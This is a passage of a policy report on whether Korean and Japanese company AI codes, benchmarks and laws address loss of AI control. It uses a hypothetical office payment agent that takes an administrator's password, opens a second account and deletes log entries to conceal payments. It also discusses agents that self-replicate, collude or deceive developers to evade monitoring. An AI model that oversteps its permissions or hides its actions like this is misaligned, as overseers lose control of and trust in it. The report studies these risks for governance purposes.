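LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, develops the EXAONE models. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) presents the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT). The researchers started from international human rights documents and added risks particular to Korean law, history and society, because they found that existing international standards may not fully capture those risks.

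| Domain | Number of risks | Some of LG's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 55 | Incitement of violence, privacy violations |
| Social Safety | 75 | Misinformation, assistance with crime |
| Korean Sensitivity | 60 | Distortion of history, inter-Korean relations |
| Future Risk | 36 | Loss of AI control, growing distrust in society |

The numbers add up to 226, although one of the entries, "Biased Political Expression", appears twice with the same description.

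LG gives "Loss of AI control" as an example for the whole Future Risk domain, but none of the 36 detailed entries has that name. Most of the coverage is in a group of five entries called "AI Agent Risks". "Self-Replication and Evolution" covers AI systems that extend their capabilities or persistence "without human authorization". "Seizure of Agent Authority" covers agents that exceed the authority people have given them, and "Multi-Agent Collusion" covers agents that coordinate without permission to manipulate systems or markets.

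LG defines "Evasion of Human Oversight" as the risk of AI systems "being used to" circumvent, block or undermine human monitoring and control. Read literally, this describes a person who uses AI to defeat oversight, which would be misuse, even though the name sounds like the clearest case of loss of control. The wording may be a formula, since "being used to" introduces most of the 226 risks, from theft to religious conflict. Still, a tester who followed the definition closely could write ten questions about malicious users and none about an agent that avoids oversight for its own purposes.

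The taxonomy goes well beyond LG's ethics principles. Their closest wording on loss of control is a promise that AI will operate "in line with the intention of the human", which is so general that it could also apply to ordinary appliances.

LG's project reviews suggest that loss of control is not yet a risk in much of its everyday work. In 2025 LG AI Research carried out ethical impact assessments on about 60 projects and identified 219 potential risks. Data problems, mainly unrepresentative data, copyright and poor data preparation, made up 60% of them. The largest issue outside data was an unclear division of responsibilities, at 14%. LG reports no category for loss of control in these results, possibly because many of the projects had no autonomous system. Project teams had implemented 82% of the agreed measures, and LG plans to reorganise the assessments around levels of risk from 2026.

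At least one LG system, EXAONE Nexus, acts with some independence. It is an AI agent that traces where training data came from. Starting from a web address, it follows links and downloads papers until it finds no further sources. LG reports that it identified sources with 81% accuracy, compared with 64% for human lawyers. Lawyers still make the final judgement on legal risk, which LG calls a "human-in-the-loop" system. This lets people check the agent's conclusions, but LG's description of Nexus doesn't cover how they would stop the agent if it visited a site it shouldn't.

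### Why LG's benchmark is a content test

LG AI Research also built a benchmark, KGC-SAFETY, with 2,260 test cases, ten for each risk in the taxonomy. LG wrote five criteria for each risk, and a response counts as inappropriate if it violates any of them.

K-EXAONE, which LG released in January 2026, scored 96.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.0% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 66.2%. In the Future Risk domain, K-EXAONE scored 95% (342 of 360 cases) and Qwen3-235B scored 54.7%.

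These figures measure what the models write. For self-replication, a tester might ask how an AI system could copy itself to another server without permission. A model that declines to explain violates none of the criteria and passes. This shows that the model won't give this user instructions, which is useful if the user is planning something harmful. It doesn't show whether the model would copy itself if it had a server, a password and a task that would be easier with a second copy running.

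A failure of this kind would barely lower the overall score. The five agent risks account for 50 of the 2,260 cases, so a model could fail all of them and still score 97.8%. K-EXAONE failed at most 18 of these 50 cases, since it failed only 18 in the whole Future Risk domain.

LG calls the benchmark "independent validation" of its taxonomy, but its own researchers wrote the taxonomy, built the benchmark and ran the comparison. They also trained EXAONE on weaknesses that testers had found using the same 226 risks. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had no such training, so part of K-EXAONE's lead probably reflects familiarity with LG's standards. Outside specialists did some of the adversarial testing, which covered six languages, but they were still looking for harmful responses. LG used the results to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely.

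K-AUT is still a useful taxonomy for LG's staff. It already lists self-replication and unauthorised action, and they could attach behaviour tests to those entries without rewriting anything.

### Samsung and its two pledges

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance. One part sets out how Samsung checks and records its data and models, and the other covers safety evaluation. Samsung's evaluators use public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability. A red team then attacks the company's own systems in a separate test environment to look for security weaknesses. If it finds any, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one before the evaluators test again.

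The benchmarks test content, and the red team tests whether an attacker can make the model misbehave. A test for loss of control would give the model an ordinary task with no attacker involved. Samsung could run one in the same separate environment, though the framework doesn't require or recommend it.

Samsung's web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, current to 26 June 2026, gives a slightly wider list of risks. Samsung checks generative AI for induced malfunctions, misuse of results, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and dangerous information. An AI Governance Council supervises development and reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. The council could report loss of control to the committee, but Samsung doesn't include it in the list of risks it checks for.

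Samsung and METR give different accounts of why the framework exists. On its ethics page, Samsung presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which companies made at the May 2024 summit. The page doesn't mention that Samsung also signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. In a footnote to a March 2025 comparison of company policies, METR (2025) lists Samsung's and IBM's documents as responses to those commitments but doesn't include them in the comparison.

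Samsung's framework contains no risk threshold and no promise to stop. It may be complete as a response to the business pledge, but it leaves out the central part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung could reply that models small enough for a refrigerator are not frontier AI, but it doesn't make that argument on its ethics page or in the framework.

### KT's eleven kinds of content

KT, a Korean telecommunications company, describes its methods in the *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), which its Responsible AI Center revised in March 2026. KT defines risk as any harm to individuals, organisations or wider ecosystems. That definition could easily include an agent that nobody can stop, but the report's risk taxonomy is much narrower.

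KT's eleven categories fall into three groups. The first covers violence, sexual material, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. The second covers political and religious neutrality, anthropomorphism, and sensitive uses such as specialist advice. The third covers privacy, illegal or unethical conduct, copyright, and weaponization. KT begins every definition with the word "Content". It defines even weaponization as content that promotes firearms or encourages the use of cyberattacks, sabotage, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

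The anthropomorphism category covers content in which an AI system claims to have emotions, consciousness or human-like rights. If the trading company's office agent wrote that it had feelings and deserved to be free, KT's evaluators could mark the answer as unsafe. But this approach would miss the agent deleting entries from the payment log if it wrote nothing about it, because there would be no content to mark.

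KT's testing follows the same logic and is quite thorough within those limits. Evaluators test the system with prompts that could lead to harmful answers and grade each response from 0 (safe) to 3. The main score is the share of responses graded 0. KT also checks whether the system refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. Several people grade the same response independently, and KT repeats the evaluation if a statistical measure of their agreement falls below 0.75. Two language models and KT's own specialists then compare and review the results.

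KT writes that it applies the method to "the model or agent", but it judges agents by their responses to prompts, as it would a chatbot. Its main safeguard, a publicly released filter called SafetyGuard, also works on responses, blocking harmful ones as a model produces them. Such a filter would be little help against an agent that sends a harmlessly worded payment instruction to the wrong account.

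KT studied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals separately with catastrophic risks, before it wrote its own taxonomy. KT's taxonomy covers weapons as a subject that a model might write about, but it doesn't cover a model that acts outside human direction. KT expects to need new categories as AI services develop and promises to keep looking for them.

### Kakao's split between AI and people

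Kakao, which operates the messaging service KakaoTalk, lists ten principles in its *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, and some come close to addressing loss of control. Under security and safety, Kakao promises safeguards and response systems for "abnormal operation of AI systems and unexpected situations". In other principles, it prepares for social consequences "that differ from design intentions" and warns against people becoming too dependent on AI. But Kakao does not describe a system that keeps running after people try to stop it.

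"Abnormal operation" could include loss of control, but it would equally describe a chatbot that crashes or answers every question in the wrong language. The principle also commits the company to managing AI strictly so that neither external nor internal factors damage or affect it. This protects the system from interference, whereas a safeguard against loss of control would protect people from the system.

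Kakao's risk management comes closer to addressing loss of control. Under its AI Safety Initiative, a set of guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, staff identify each risk, assess it and plan a response. They separate "technical" risks, which the AI generates, from "ethical" risks, which a person generates, so they already have to ask whether the AI or a person is responsible. Loss of control would belong with the technical risks and misuse with the ethical ones.

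Kakao's technical risk group covers everything that goes wrong that is not caused by a person. A made-up restaurant address would be in the same group as an agent that hides its actions from the operator, and Kakao gives no examples that distinguish them. Its developer checklist has seven items, including bias and transparency, at four stages from planning to operation. A developer could complete it for an agent without testing the stop button, unless an item other than bias or transparency requires that test.

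### The documents on the four-level scale

| Document | Level | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 framework | 3 | "loss of control", with reviews "quarterly" |
| Naver, version 2.0 | 1 | "continuously oversee and improve our AI" |
| LG, ethics principles | 1 | "in line with the intention of the human" |
| LG, K-AUT and KGC-SAFETY | 3, content tests only | "Loss of AI control", with at least "10 test cases per category" |
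| Samsung, safety framework | 0 | "toxicity, bias, truthfulness and overall reliability" |
| Samsung, ethics page | 0 | "misuse of generated results" |
| KT, technical report | 0 | "Content", at the start of every category |
| Kakao, principles and risk framework | 1 | "abnormal operation of AI systems" |

Some of these placements are borderline. Naver's 2024 framework reaches level 3 because it requires a review every three months, but it would drop to level 2 if level 3 required a described test or a consequence for failing it. LG reaches level 3 because it tests every risk on its list, but it would also drop to level 2 if only behaviour tests counted.

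Naver's version 2.0 is the weakest of the level 1 documents. Naver's promise to oversee its AI may mean only ordinary quality control, and a stricter reader could put the document at 0. Samsung uses similar language about its Governance Council, but the council oversees developers' work, so Samsung's ethics page stays at 0. The one-level gap between the two companies means little. The gap between Naver's two frameworks means more, because the older one has a named risk and a timetable that the newer one lacks.

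The first disputed question was whether companies cover loss of control under other names. These Korean documents mostly do not. Kakao's wording is broad enough to include it, and the resulting harm could fit within Naver's nine cells, but staff would not learn from either document that an AI system might resist correction. LG's entries on self-replication and agents' authority do make that clear, even without the exact phrase "loss of control".

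Kakao's place on the scale may change soonest. At the company's developer conference on 13 October 2026, its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, said Kakao was building a system to detect, assess and respond to risks as AI agents spread (Park, 2026, *Kakao Speeds Up Safety Measures for AI Agents*). Kim said technical measures for detecting those risks would soon reach Kakao's services. In *AI Safety Moves from Self-Checks to Outside Verification*, Yoo (2026) describes Kakao and Naver as extending safety management from models to services and agents, while companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring in outside evaluators.

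Plans for agent safety can still leave out loss of control. A detector for leaked phone numbers or fraudulent purchases would be valuable to KakaoTalk's users but would leave Kakao at level 1. Kakao would reach level 3 if it published a behaviour test of whether its agents stop when a user withdraws permission, and withheld any agent that did not stop. None of the Korean documents in the table contains a behaviour test.

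## What Korea's AI Basic Act requires

A Korean company can drop loss of control from its own code, as Naver did in 2026, without penalty. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, is binding, and since 22 January 2026 it has required developers of the most powerful AI systems to look for risks, reduce them and report the results. But these duties, in Article 32, do not single out loss of control, and when the Act took effect the government believed they applied to no existing model. Korean officials have warned about AI that evades human control, but they did so in the notes to non-binding ethics principles.

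### Three sets of duties

Most of the Act concerns support for the AI industry. Korean lawmakers put that share at 80–90%, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview for the Stimson Center, a US think tank. The contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows 46 articles in the amended Act, and six of them contain the main duties on companies.

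Under the transparency rules, companies must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI. Images, video or audio that people could mistake for real must carry a clear disclosure, while other AI-generated content needs only an invisible label, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The draft decree of September 2025 exempted systems that a company uses only for internal business, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. On that wording, the Seoul trading company would not have had to label its office agent, and a label would not have helped anyone stop it.

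Companies nevertheless ask about transparency more than anything else. Jo (2026) reports in *Interpretation Gaps throughout the AI Basic Act* that the government's support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency rules.

The Act places heavier duties on operators of high-impact AI, who must manage risks, explain results, protect users, put people in charge of oversight and keep records. The ministry's *High-Impact AI Operator Responsibility Guidelines* devote about six pages to human supervision, with recruitment as a worked example. The oversight duty is the Act's closest binding requirement to one on loss of control, but like other oversight clauses it reaches only level 1 on the four-level scale.

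The category is also narrow. In Jie's account, it covers fully automated systems in critical sectors such as energy, transport and finance. In January the government said that no domestic service qualified, though highly autonomous vehicles might later. If full automation is the test, a company might escape these duties by having a manager approve each decision, even if the manager approves everything without reading it. Critics have objected to other exclusions. Hyundai Steel's robotic patrol dogs, which opponents described as tools for monitoring workers, would probably fall outside the category, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported in *"AI Responsibility" for Harm to Life and Safety* that the government began revising its guidelines in September 2026 to make the criteria more specific.

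The third set of duties, in Article 32, covers high-performance AI. It matters most for this report because it depends mainly on how powerful a model is, whatever field it is used in.

### Article 32 and the rules beneath it

According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 requires the operator to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The operator must also submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

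In practice, this makes a risk register compulsory without specifying what it must contain. A developer could list biased answers, leaked data and advice on weapons, leave out loss of control, and argue that it had complied. The ministry would have little basis for objecting, because the Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions but never defines it. *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Kim and Hong, 2026) calls this a gap that leaves the scope of the safety duties unclear.

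Three further layers of rules fill in some of the detail:

1. The enforcement decree sets the compute threshold that brings a system under Article 32.
2. A ministry notice, which Article 32 itself calls for, would set out how companies must comply. It would be binding.
3. Guidelines add methods, examples and forms. They are not binding.

The ministry released its safety guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*, the guidelines explain how to decide whether a system is covered, who is responsible for it, and how to handle incidents internally and report them externally. They call on companies to address "reasonably foreseeable risks". Digital Policy Alert's summary lists no individual risks, so it is unclear from the summary whether the guidelines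 name loss of control (통제 상실 or 통제력 상실 in Korean).

A developer would struggle to call loss of control unforeseeable. Korea's AI Safety Institute (2025) asked in a slide presentation whether people would be able to control general-purpose AI in the future, and the Hugging Face breach followed in 2026. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" therefore gives the ministry a decent argument that a developer should consider the risk. However, that argument rests on guidelines whose own text calls them a reference that the ministry may revise.

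The decree changed in July 2026, but apparently not in a way that affects these duties. *Advance Notice of the Amended AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree*, by the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), lists five subjects in the draft the ministry opened for comment in May: groups who have difficulty using AI, public procurement, help with the cost of AI services, start-up funding, and research institutes. None of them concerns Article 32. The ministry planned to bring the amendment into force on 21 July. A month later, a trade association still described the threshold and other conditions for Article 32 as before.

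That association is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. On 24 August 2026 it sent the ministry a detailed response to the draft safety notice (BSA, 2026). At that date the notice was still a proposal with no binding force, and the only rules on Article 32 were the law, the decree and the non-binding guidelines. If the ministry finalises it, the notice would define key terms, specify which computing work counts towards the threshold, extend the duties to some companies that modify other developers' models, and set short deadlines for reporting incidents.

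### Which models count

Article 32 applies only to a system that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A dangerous system trained with less compute would therefore be exempt.

The decree sets the threshold as the total number of operations used in training, however long they take. Lee's overview describes it as a number of operations per second, which would measure speed rather than the total.

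People usually estimate that total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

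Suppose a Korean developer trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. These are invented round numbers.

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24

The result is 1.8% of the threshold. To reach 10^26 with the same model, the developer would need about 556 trillion tokens, or 56 times as much text. A company can therefore build a large and useful model that stays far below the Article 32 threshold.

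Further training can push a model over the threshold if it is already close. BSA reports that the draft notice would count all computing work related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, except work that did not materially improve performance. A much larger hypothetical model, with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion training tokens, would total 9.6 × 10^25, just below the 10^26 threshold. If a second company then trained it on another 4 trillion tokens, that would add 4.8 × 10^24 and bring the total slightly over the threshold. If the model also met the other two conditions, the second company would take on all the duties of Article 32, although it did less than 5% of the training.

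The rule of thumb is only one way to estimate compute. The 2025 draft guidelines offered several methods, including theoretical and statistical estimates, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A developer near the threshold might get different answers from different methods. ITIF's broader objection to compute thresholds applies to all of them.

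Jie reported that in January 2026 the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Newer models make that judgement doubtful. In September Park Jong-jin (2026), in *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon: "No" to Slowing AI*, mentioned that some people call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first AGI, and noted fears that attackers would misuse Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It would be hard to argue that such models do not use state-of-the-art technology, or that they pose no broad risk. A model must also meet the compute condition, which is harder to judge from outside. BSA did not name any covered model in its August letter, even though some of its members would be the most likely to have one.

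The January view is therefore unreliable for the leading American models but probably still right for most Korean ones. If so, Article 32 has not yet required companies such as Kakao or KT to do anything about the risks of their own models.

### What companies would have to report

The draft notice gives companies 24 hours to report incidents, while the 2025 version allowed seven days for a serious incident. The 2025 version also required routine reports within three months of confirmation that a system was covered and within one month of a material change or a new risk, followed by yearly submissions. BSA's letter deals only with incident reporting.

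| Rules | First report | Further reports |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 2025 draft | 7 days after a serious incident | Yearly submissions |
| Korea, August 2026 draft | 24 hours after learning of the incident | Initial response within 7 days of the first report, outcome within 15 days of it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 if the incident may have caused a death, or 2 for the widest harms | Not covered in BSA's comparison |
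| California's frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not covered in BSA's comparison |

The definition of an incident matters more for loss of control than the deadline does. The draft notice defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. A safety incident occurs when an AI failure or similar event causes such harm, or causes serious harm to public safety.

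Suppose the trading company's runaway agent was built on a covered model. If its payments lost the company money, the event might be an incident, because Korea's constitution includes property among the basic rights. If the bank blocked every payment, the agent would still have escaped its owners' control, but nobody would have suffered the kind of harm the draft describes. The developer could then reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

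Under California's law, which BSA describes in a footnote, critical incidents include loss of control of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build) that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its own developer to evade control or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would therefore have to report some near misses in California that it might not have to report in Korea.

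BSA wants the ministry to define both risk and incident by concrete harm, such as death, serious injury or substantial property damage, rather than copy those categories. It argues that because basic rights in Korea also include equality, privacy and free expression, a cautious company might report every inaccurate answer, and officials would then have to search for the dangerous cases among trivial ones. BSA also warns that companies might assess fewer risks to avoid having to report them. That would leave even more out of company documents. These concerns are reasonable, but a definition based only on death, injury and damage would exclude most early signs of loss of control, which are likely to appear in tests and near misses before anyone is hurt. The ministry could solve both problems by keeping a high threshold for harm and adding a separate category for systems that evade control.

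### Fines and the grace period

A company that breaks the rules can expect a corrective order first. According to Jie, it faces a fine only if it ignores the order, and the fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,300). Lee mentions other grounds for a fine, such as a foreign company's failure to appoint an agent in Korea. The maximum under the EU AI Act is €35 million, roughly 2,000 times as much. The Korean maximum is trivial for a company that can afford 10^26 operations of training compute.

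For now, companies face little risk of even that fine. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, without investigations or administrative penalties, and said it might extend it. Regular enforcement can therefore begin in January 2027 at the earliest. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception to the grace period for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. An agent that evaded control but did little damage would probably not fall under that exception.

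Lee recommends higher fines, introduced in stages, instead of a longer grace period. A company that considered only the Act's fine would have little reason to spend much on compliance, although a public order from the ministry could also embarrass the company or drive away customers.

### Industry's objections and the case for the duties

Software companies mainly object that the rules are unclear and may soon change. In December 2025 BSA asked the government to postpone Articles 31 to 36, which contain all three sets of duties. In August 2026 it asked the ministry to delay the safety notice until a working group on reform of the Act had finished. The ministry set up that group in March 2026 with academics, civil society organisations and industry associations, including BSA. BSA expects the group to discuss whether compute is still the right criterion, and fears that companies will build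 procedures for rules that the government then replaces.

BSA's argument for delaying the notice has some merit, but Article 32 already applies. A delay would leave companies with the same duties and less explanation of how to meet them, and BSA also complains that the terms are too vague. It might be better to finalise the definitions now and leave the threshold to the working group.

BSA has a stronger argument about who should bear the duties. The company that added 4 trillion tokens in the example above would have to assess risks from the model's whole life, including the original developer's training. It may not know what data that developer used or how the model performed in earlier tests. The original developer has that information but would have no duties under Article 32, because its own model stayed below the threshold. BSA proposes that each company be responsible only for risks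 that it can know about and control. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), had made a similar point about the draft decree, asking the ministry to separate the duties of those who build AI systems from the duties of those who put them into services.

But such a division could leave a gap. An agent might evade control only when one company's model is combined with another company's tools and passwords. Each company could then blame the other, unless the rules made someone responsible for testing the combination. BSA also wants Article 32 to apply to models but not to the systems built from them, which would widen this gap.

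In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply with the Act. This is good evidence of confusion about the law as a whole, but it does little to show a problem with Article 32, since hardly any start-up will train a model with 10^26 operations.

The government makes a modest case for the law. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters in January that the law was meant to let people use AI "with a sense of trust", and that it had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and deputy prime minister, argued in September that Korea must not slow down but needs brakes that work.

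The ministry's budget suggests that safety comes second to AI development. *AI Breaches and Hacking Continue* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) reports figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from the ministry. The ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure the following year and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. The ratio alone does not prove neglect, because data centres and chips cost more than testers. Still, officials who receive risk assessments from frontier developers will need people who can check them.

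The companies' own record is the better argument for a legal duty on loss of control. Naver could delete the risk from its framework without giving a reason, and Samsung could publish a framework without a threshold. Article 32 lets an official ask a covered developer which risks it looked for and why it left one out. That power would be useful even with a small fine, and more useful if the notice required developers to consider a short list of severe risks, including loss of control.

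Some lawmakers want the Act to go further. Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *From Managing High-Risk AI to Looser Output Labels* (An Se-jun, 2026). Kim Hyun's bill would make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risk of malfunctions when it connects to outside systems. Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with a committee and two were still open for comment. The permissions rule could cover agents that the compute threshold misses, but it would need a test as well, because the trading company had also limited its agent's permissions.

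Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that Korea lacked adequate procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident, as Kim Dong-won reported in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* Ten months after the Act took effect, Kang also found it unclear which companies had which duties.

### What the national ethics principles say about control

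On 21 August 2026, three days before BSA sent its letter, the Korean government published the *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles* (2026). Article 27 of the Act provides for such principles, but they have no legal force. The document sets out three values, including human dignity, and seven principles, including safety and reliability.

The main text deals with human control in two places. Under the human-centredness principle, people who build or use AI should try to make it possible for a person to intervene "where necessary". Under the reliability principle, they should try to keep AI within its intended purpose and granted permissions. The safety principle mentions misuse and outside attacks, but not a system that evades control. On the four-level scale, this text is at level 1, alongside Naver's version 2.0 and Kakao's principles.

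The explanatory notes are much more specific. They label the passage on intervention "controllability" (통제가능성) and state that people can no longer supervise every step an AI system takes. They recommend that suppliers define the system's role and provide a way to check, restrict or stop it. Another note warns about AI that exceeds its permissions or gains unauthorised access to other systems, and advises suppliers to prepare a response. At the trading company, this would have meant limiting what the agent could reach through the mailbox before it found the administrator's password.

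In a note on safety, the ministries then describe what amounts to loss of control. They write that as AI becomes more autonomous, it may deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself regardless of what people intended. They present these as possible new forms of risk and advise suppliers to have ways to prevent, limit and respond to them. This reaches level 2 but falls short of level 3 because the notes set no test or threshold and the action they recommend is optional.

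The notes also include a disclaimer that they do not widen the principles or add new duties, so a company cannot breach them by leaving loss of control out of its code. But it can no longer say that the risk is absent from Korean policy, and the ministry could copy the same sentence into its safety notice, where it would have legal force for covered models.

The ministries also plan to publish a self-assessment checklist for companies. If the checklist included a behaviour test for agents, it would fill a gap in the companies' own documents.

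## What Japanese companies' codes and official guidance say

No Japanese company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Japan's AI law has no penalties. Large companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and NEC decide for themselves what to write about AI risk, with guidance from two ministries and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed under Japan's presidency. Loss of control appears only briefly in these documents, most clearly in a phrase about robots and a line about models that copy themselves.

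### A law without penalties

The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group, counts 28 articles in the Act, of which only Article 7 in effect applies to companies. None of the articles carries a penalty, so a Japanese developer that leaves loss of control out of its risk register faces no fine under the Act. Article 32 of Korea's AI law, by contrast, requires covered developers to report on their models' risks.

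One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies against ignoring the subject, because two sets of non-binding guidance cover what the Act leaves out. The government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the first in December 2025, under Article 13 of the Act, to encourage voluntary efforts by everyone who develops or uses AI. The second, the AI Guidelines for Business, is older and more detailed. The Act may also change. In a plan the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, the government promised to keep the whole system under constant review.

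### Control in the guidelines for business

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* on 31 March 2026. The ministries issued the first version in April 2024 to replace three older sets of guidelines and have revised it each March since. The guidelines divide companies into developers that build and train AI systems, providers that put those systems into products and services, and business users. A company can have more than one role.

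The ministries' *Overview of the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.2)* (2026) groups its recommendations under ten headings, including safety, fairness and security. Companies follow the recommendations voluntarily, taking into account the level of risk and their own resources.

The main passage on human control is under safety in the ministries' draft of 12 March 2026. The ministries write that every company should ensure that people can control its AI, which they call 制御可能性 (controllability), including through regular, objective monitoring where necessary. The effort should match how serious and how likely a violation of people's rights would be, whether from the use of the AI or from unintended behaviour.

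"Unintended behaviour" could describe an agent that evades its operator or one that misreads an invoice. The passage doesn't mention a system that resists human intervention, so it reaches level 1 on the four-level scale. Under the security heading, the ministries address almost the opposite risk by asking companies to prevent tampering that would change an AI system's behaviour or make it stop.

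A second passage goes further. The draft tells developers and providers to look for ways to minimise certain risks, and its first example is 連動するロボットの制御不能, meaning that robots linked to the AI become uncontrollable. This is literally loss of control, but 制御 is also the ordinary engineering word for operating a machine, so 制御不能 could mean only that a robot arm has stopped responding to its controller because of a loose cable. The passage narrowly reaches level 2, and only for robots, so an office agent that kept sending payments would not fit the example.

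The ministries start from the idea that people should master AI as a tool. They warn against a society in which people depend on it too much or someone uses it to control human behaviour. This view leads more naturally to advice on using AI carefully than to asking whether it might work against its users.

### Twenty-one risks, without this one

The ministries' appendix has a table with 21 examples of AI risks in two groups. According to their *Overview of the Appendix to the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.2)* (2026), they organised the table to help companies identify risks as comprehensively as possible.

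| Group | Number of examples | Some of the ministries' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risks, mainly specific to AI | 6 | False output, attacks on AI systems, accidents that endanger life |
| Social risks, which AI may also increase | 15 | Misuse, excessive dependence, job losses, energy use |

The list covers three risks that are easy to confuse with loss of control: misuse and excessive dependence, which have their own entries, and ordinary malfunctions, which fall under several technical entries. It has no entry for loss of control itself. An uncontrollable robot might fall under accidents that endanger life, but a company that started from this entry would look for injuries and have little reason to check whether an office agent can keep its access after someone withdraws it.

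The ministries caution that the table is only a set of examples and doesn't cover every risk, so the omission of loss of control doesn't mean they have ruled it out. In practice, though, companies are likely to copy a ready-made table. The lawyer Yuka Minoda (2026) reprints it in full in *Key Points of the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.2)*, an article on how companies can use the guidelines. A safety team that used the 21 entries as its risk register would be following official advice but would have nothing on loss of control.

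The guidelines can also shape the companies' codes more directly. The ministries suggest that a company base its AI policy on their common headings, add others if it wishes, and publish the policy where necessary. They also supply a checklist and a worksheet. A company can therefore repeat gaps in the official text without deciding to leave the risk out.

### What version 1.2 added on agents

The biggest change in the 2026 version concerns AI agents and "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving vehicles. The ministries define an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. A footnote in the draft extends the definition to systems with only some autonomy, so the advice also covers an agent that asks permission for a few steps.

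The new risks Minoda lists include actions that people did not intend, more ways for attackers to get in, malicious code, and 制御の困難化 (control becoming more difficult). The ministries' slides from March 2026 attribute this difficulty to the complex internal structure of agents and physical AI. This is close to level 2 but falls short, because a system can be hard to control, as a large aircraft is, without any suggestion that it might evade the people in charge.

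The safeguards are more specific than the warnings. The ministries recommend giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs, limiting the data it handles and the outside tools it can use, and building in points where a person decides. They also say business users should regularly check the record of the agent's actions.

The slides also warn developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are a plausible explanation and don't reveal how it reached that decision. An auditor who asks an agent why it made a payment may therefore get a sensible answer that has little to do with the real cause.

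Suppose the Seoul trading company opens an office in Osaka and installs the same payment agent. A Japanese software firm supplies the agent, which runs on a model that another company trained. Under the guidelines, the company that trained the model is the developer, the software firm is the provider and the Osaka office is the business user.

The software firm would do the most to prevent the accident. If it followed the advice on permissions, the agent could read invoices but not the rest of the mailbox, and it would never see the administrator's password. The office would have a manager approve large payments. In case the manager approves everything unread, a footnote to the ministries' draft mentions a proposal that people who approve an AI's judgement should first work out their own reasons for approving it. This would be hard to keep up with 200 requests a day, but the office might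 send the manager only the more important ones.

Suppose someone at the software firm gives the agent too much access by mistake. The agent finds the password, opens a second account and deletes entries from the log. The office checks the log every Friday, as the ministries advise, and finds nothing wrong. The guidelines also ask companies to prepare a response to safety failures, which would help once somebody noticed the missing money. But the safeguards in the ministries' slides don't include a test of whether the agent stops when a person withdraws its permission. If the software firm had run such a test before selling the product, it would have learned that its agent looked for another way to pay.

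Version 1.2 has less on groups of agents that work together, which the ministries call "agentic AI". They define the term only in a footnote, note that such systems may increase existing risks, and leave the details to later years. The slides date from March 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. If the ministries keep to their usual timetable, they will publish the next version around March 2027.

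### Self-replication in the Hiroshima code

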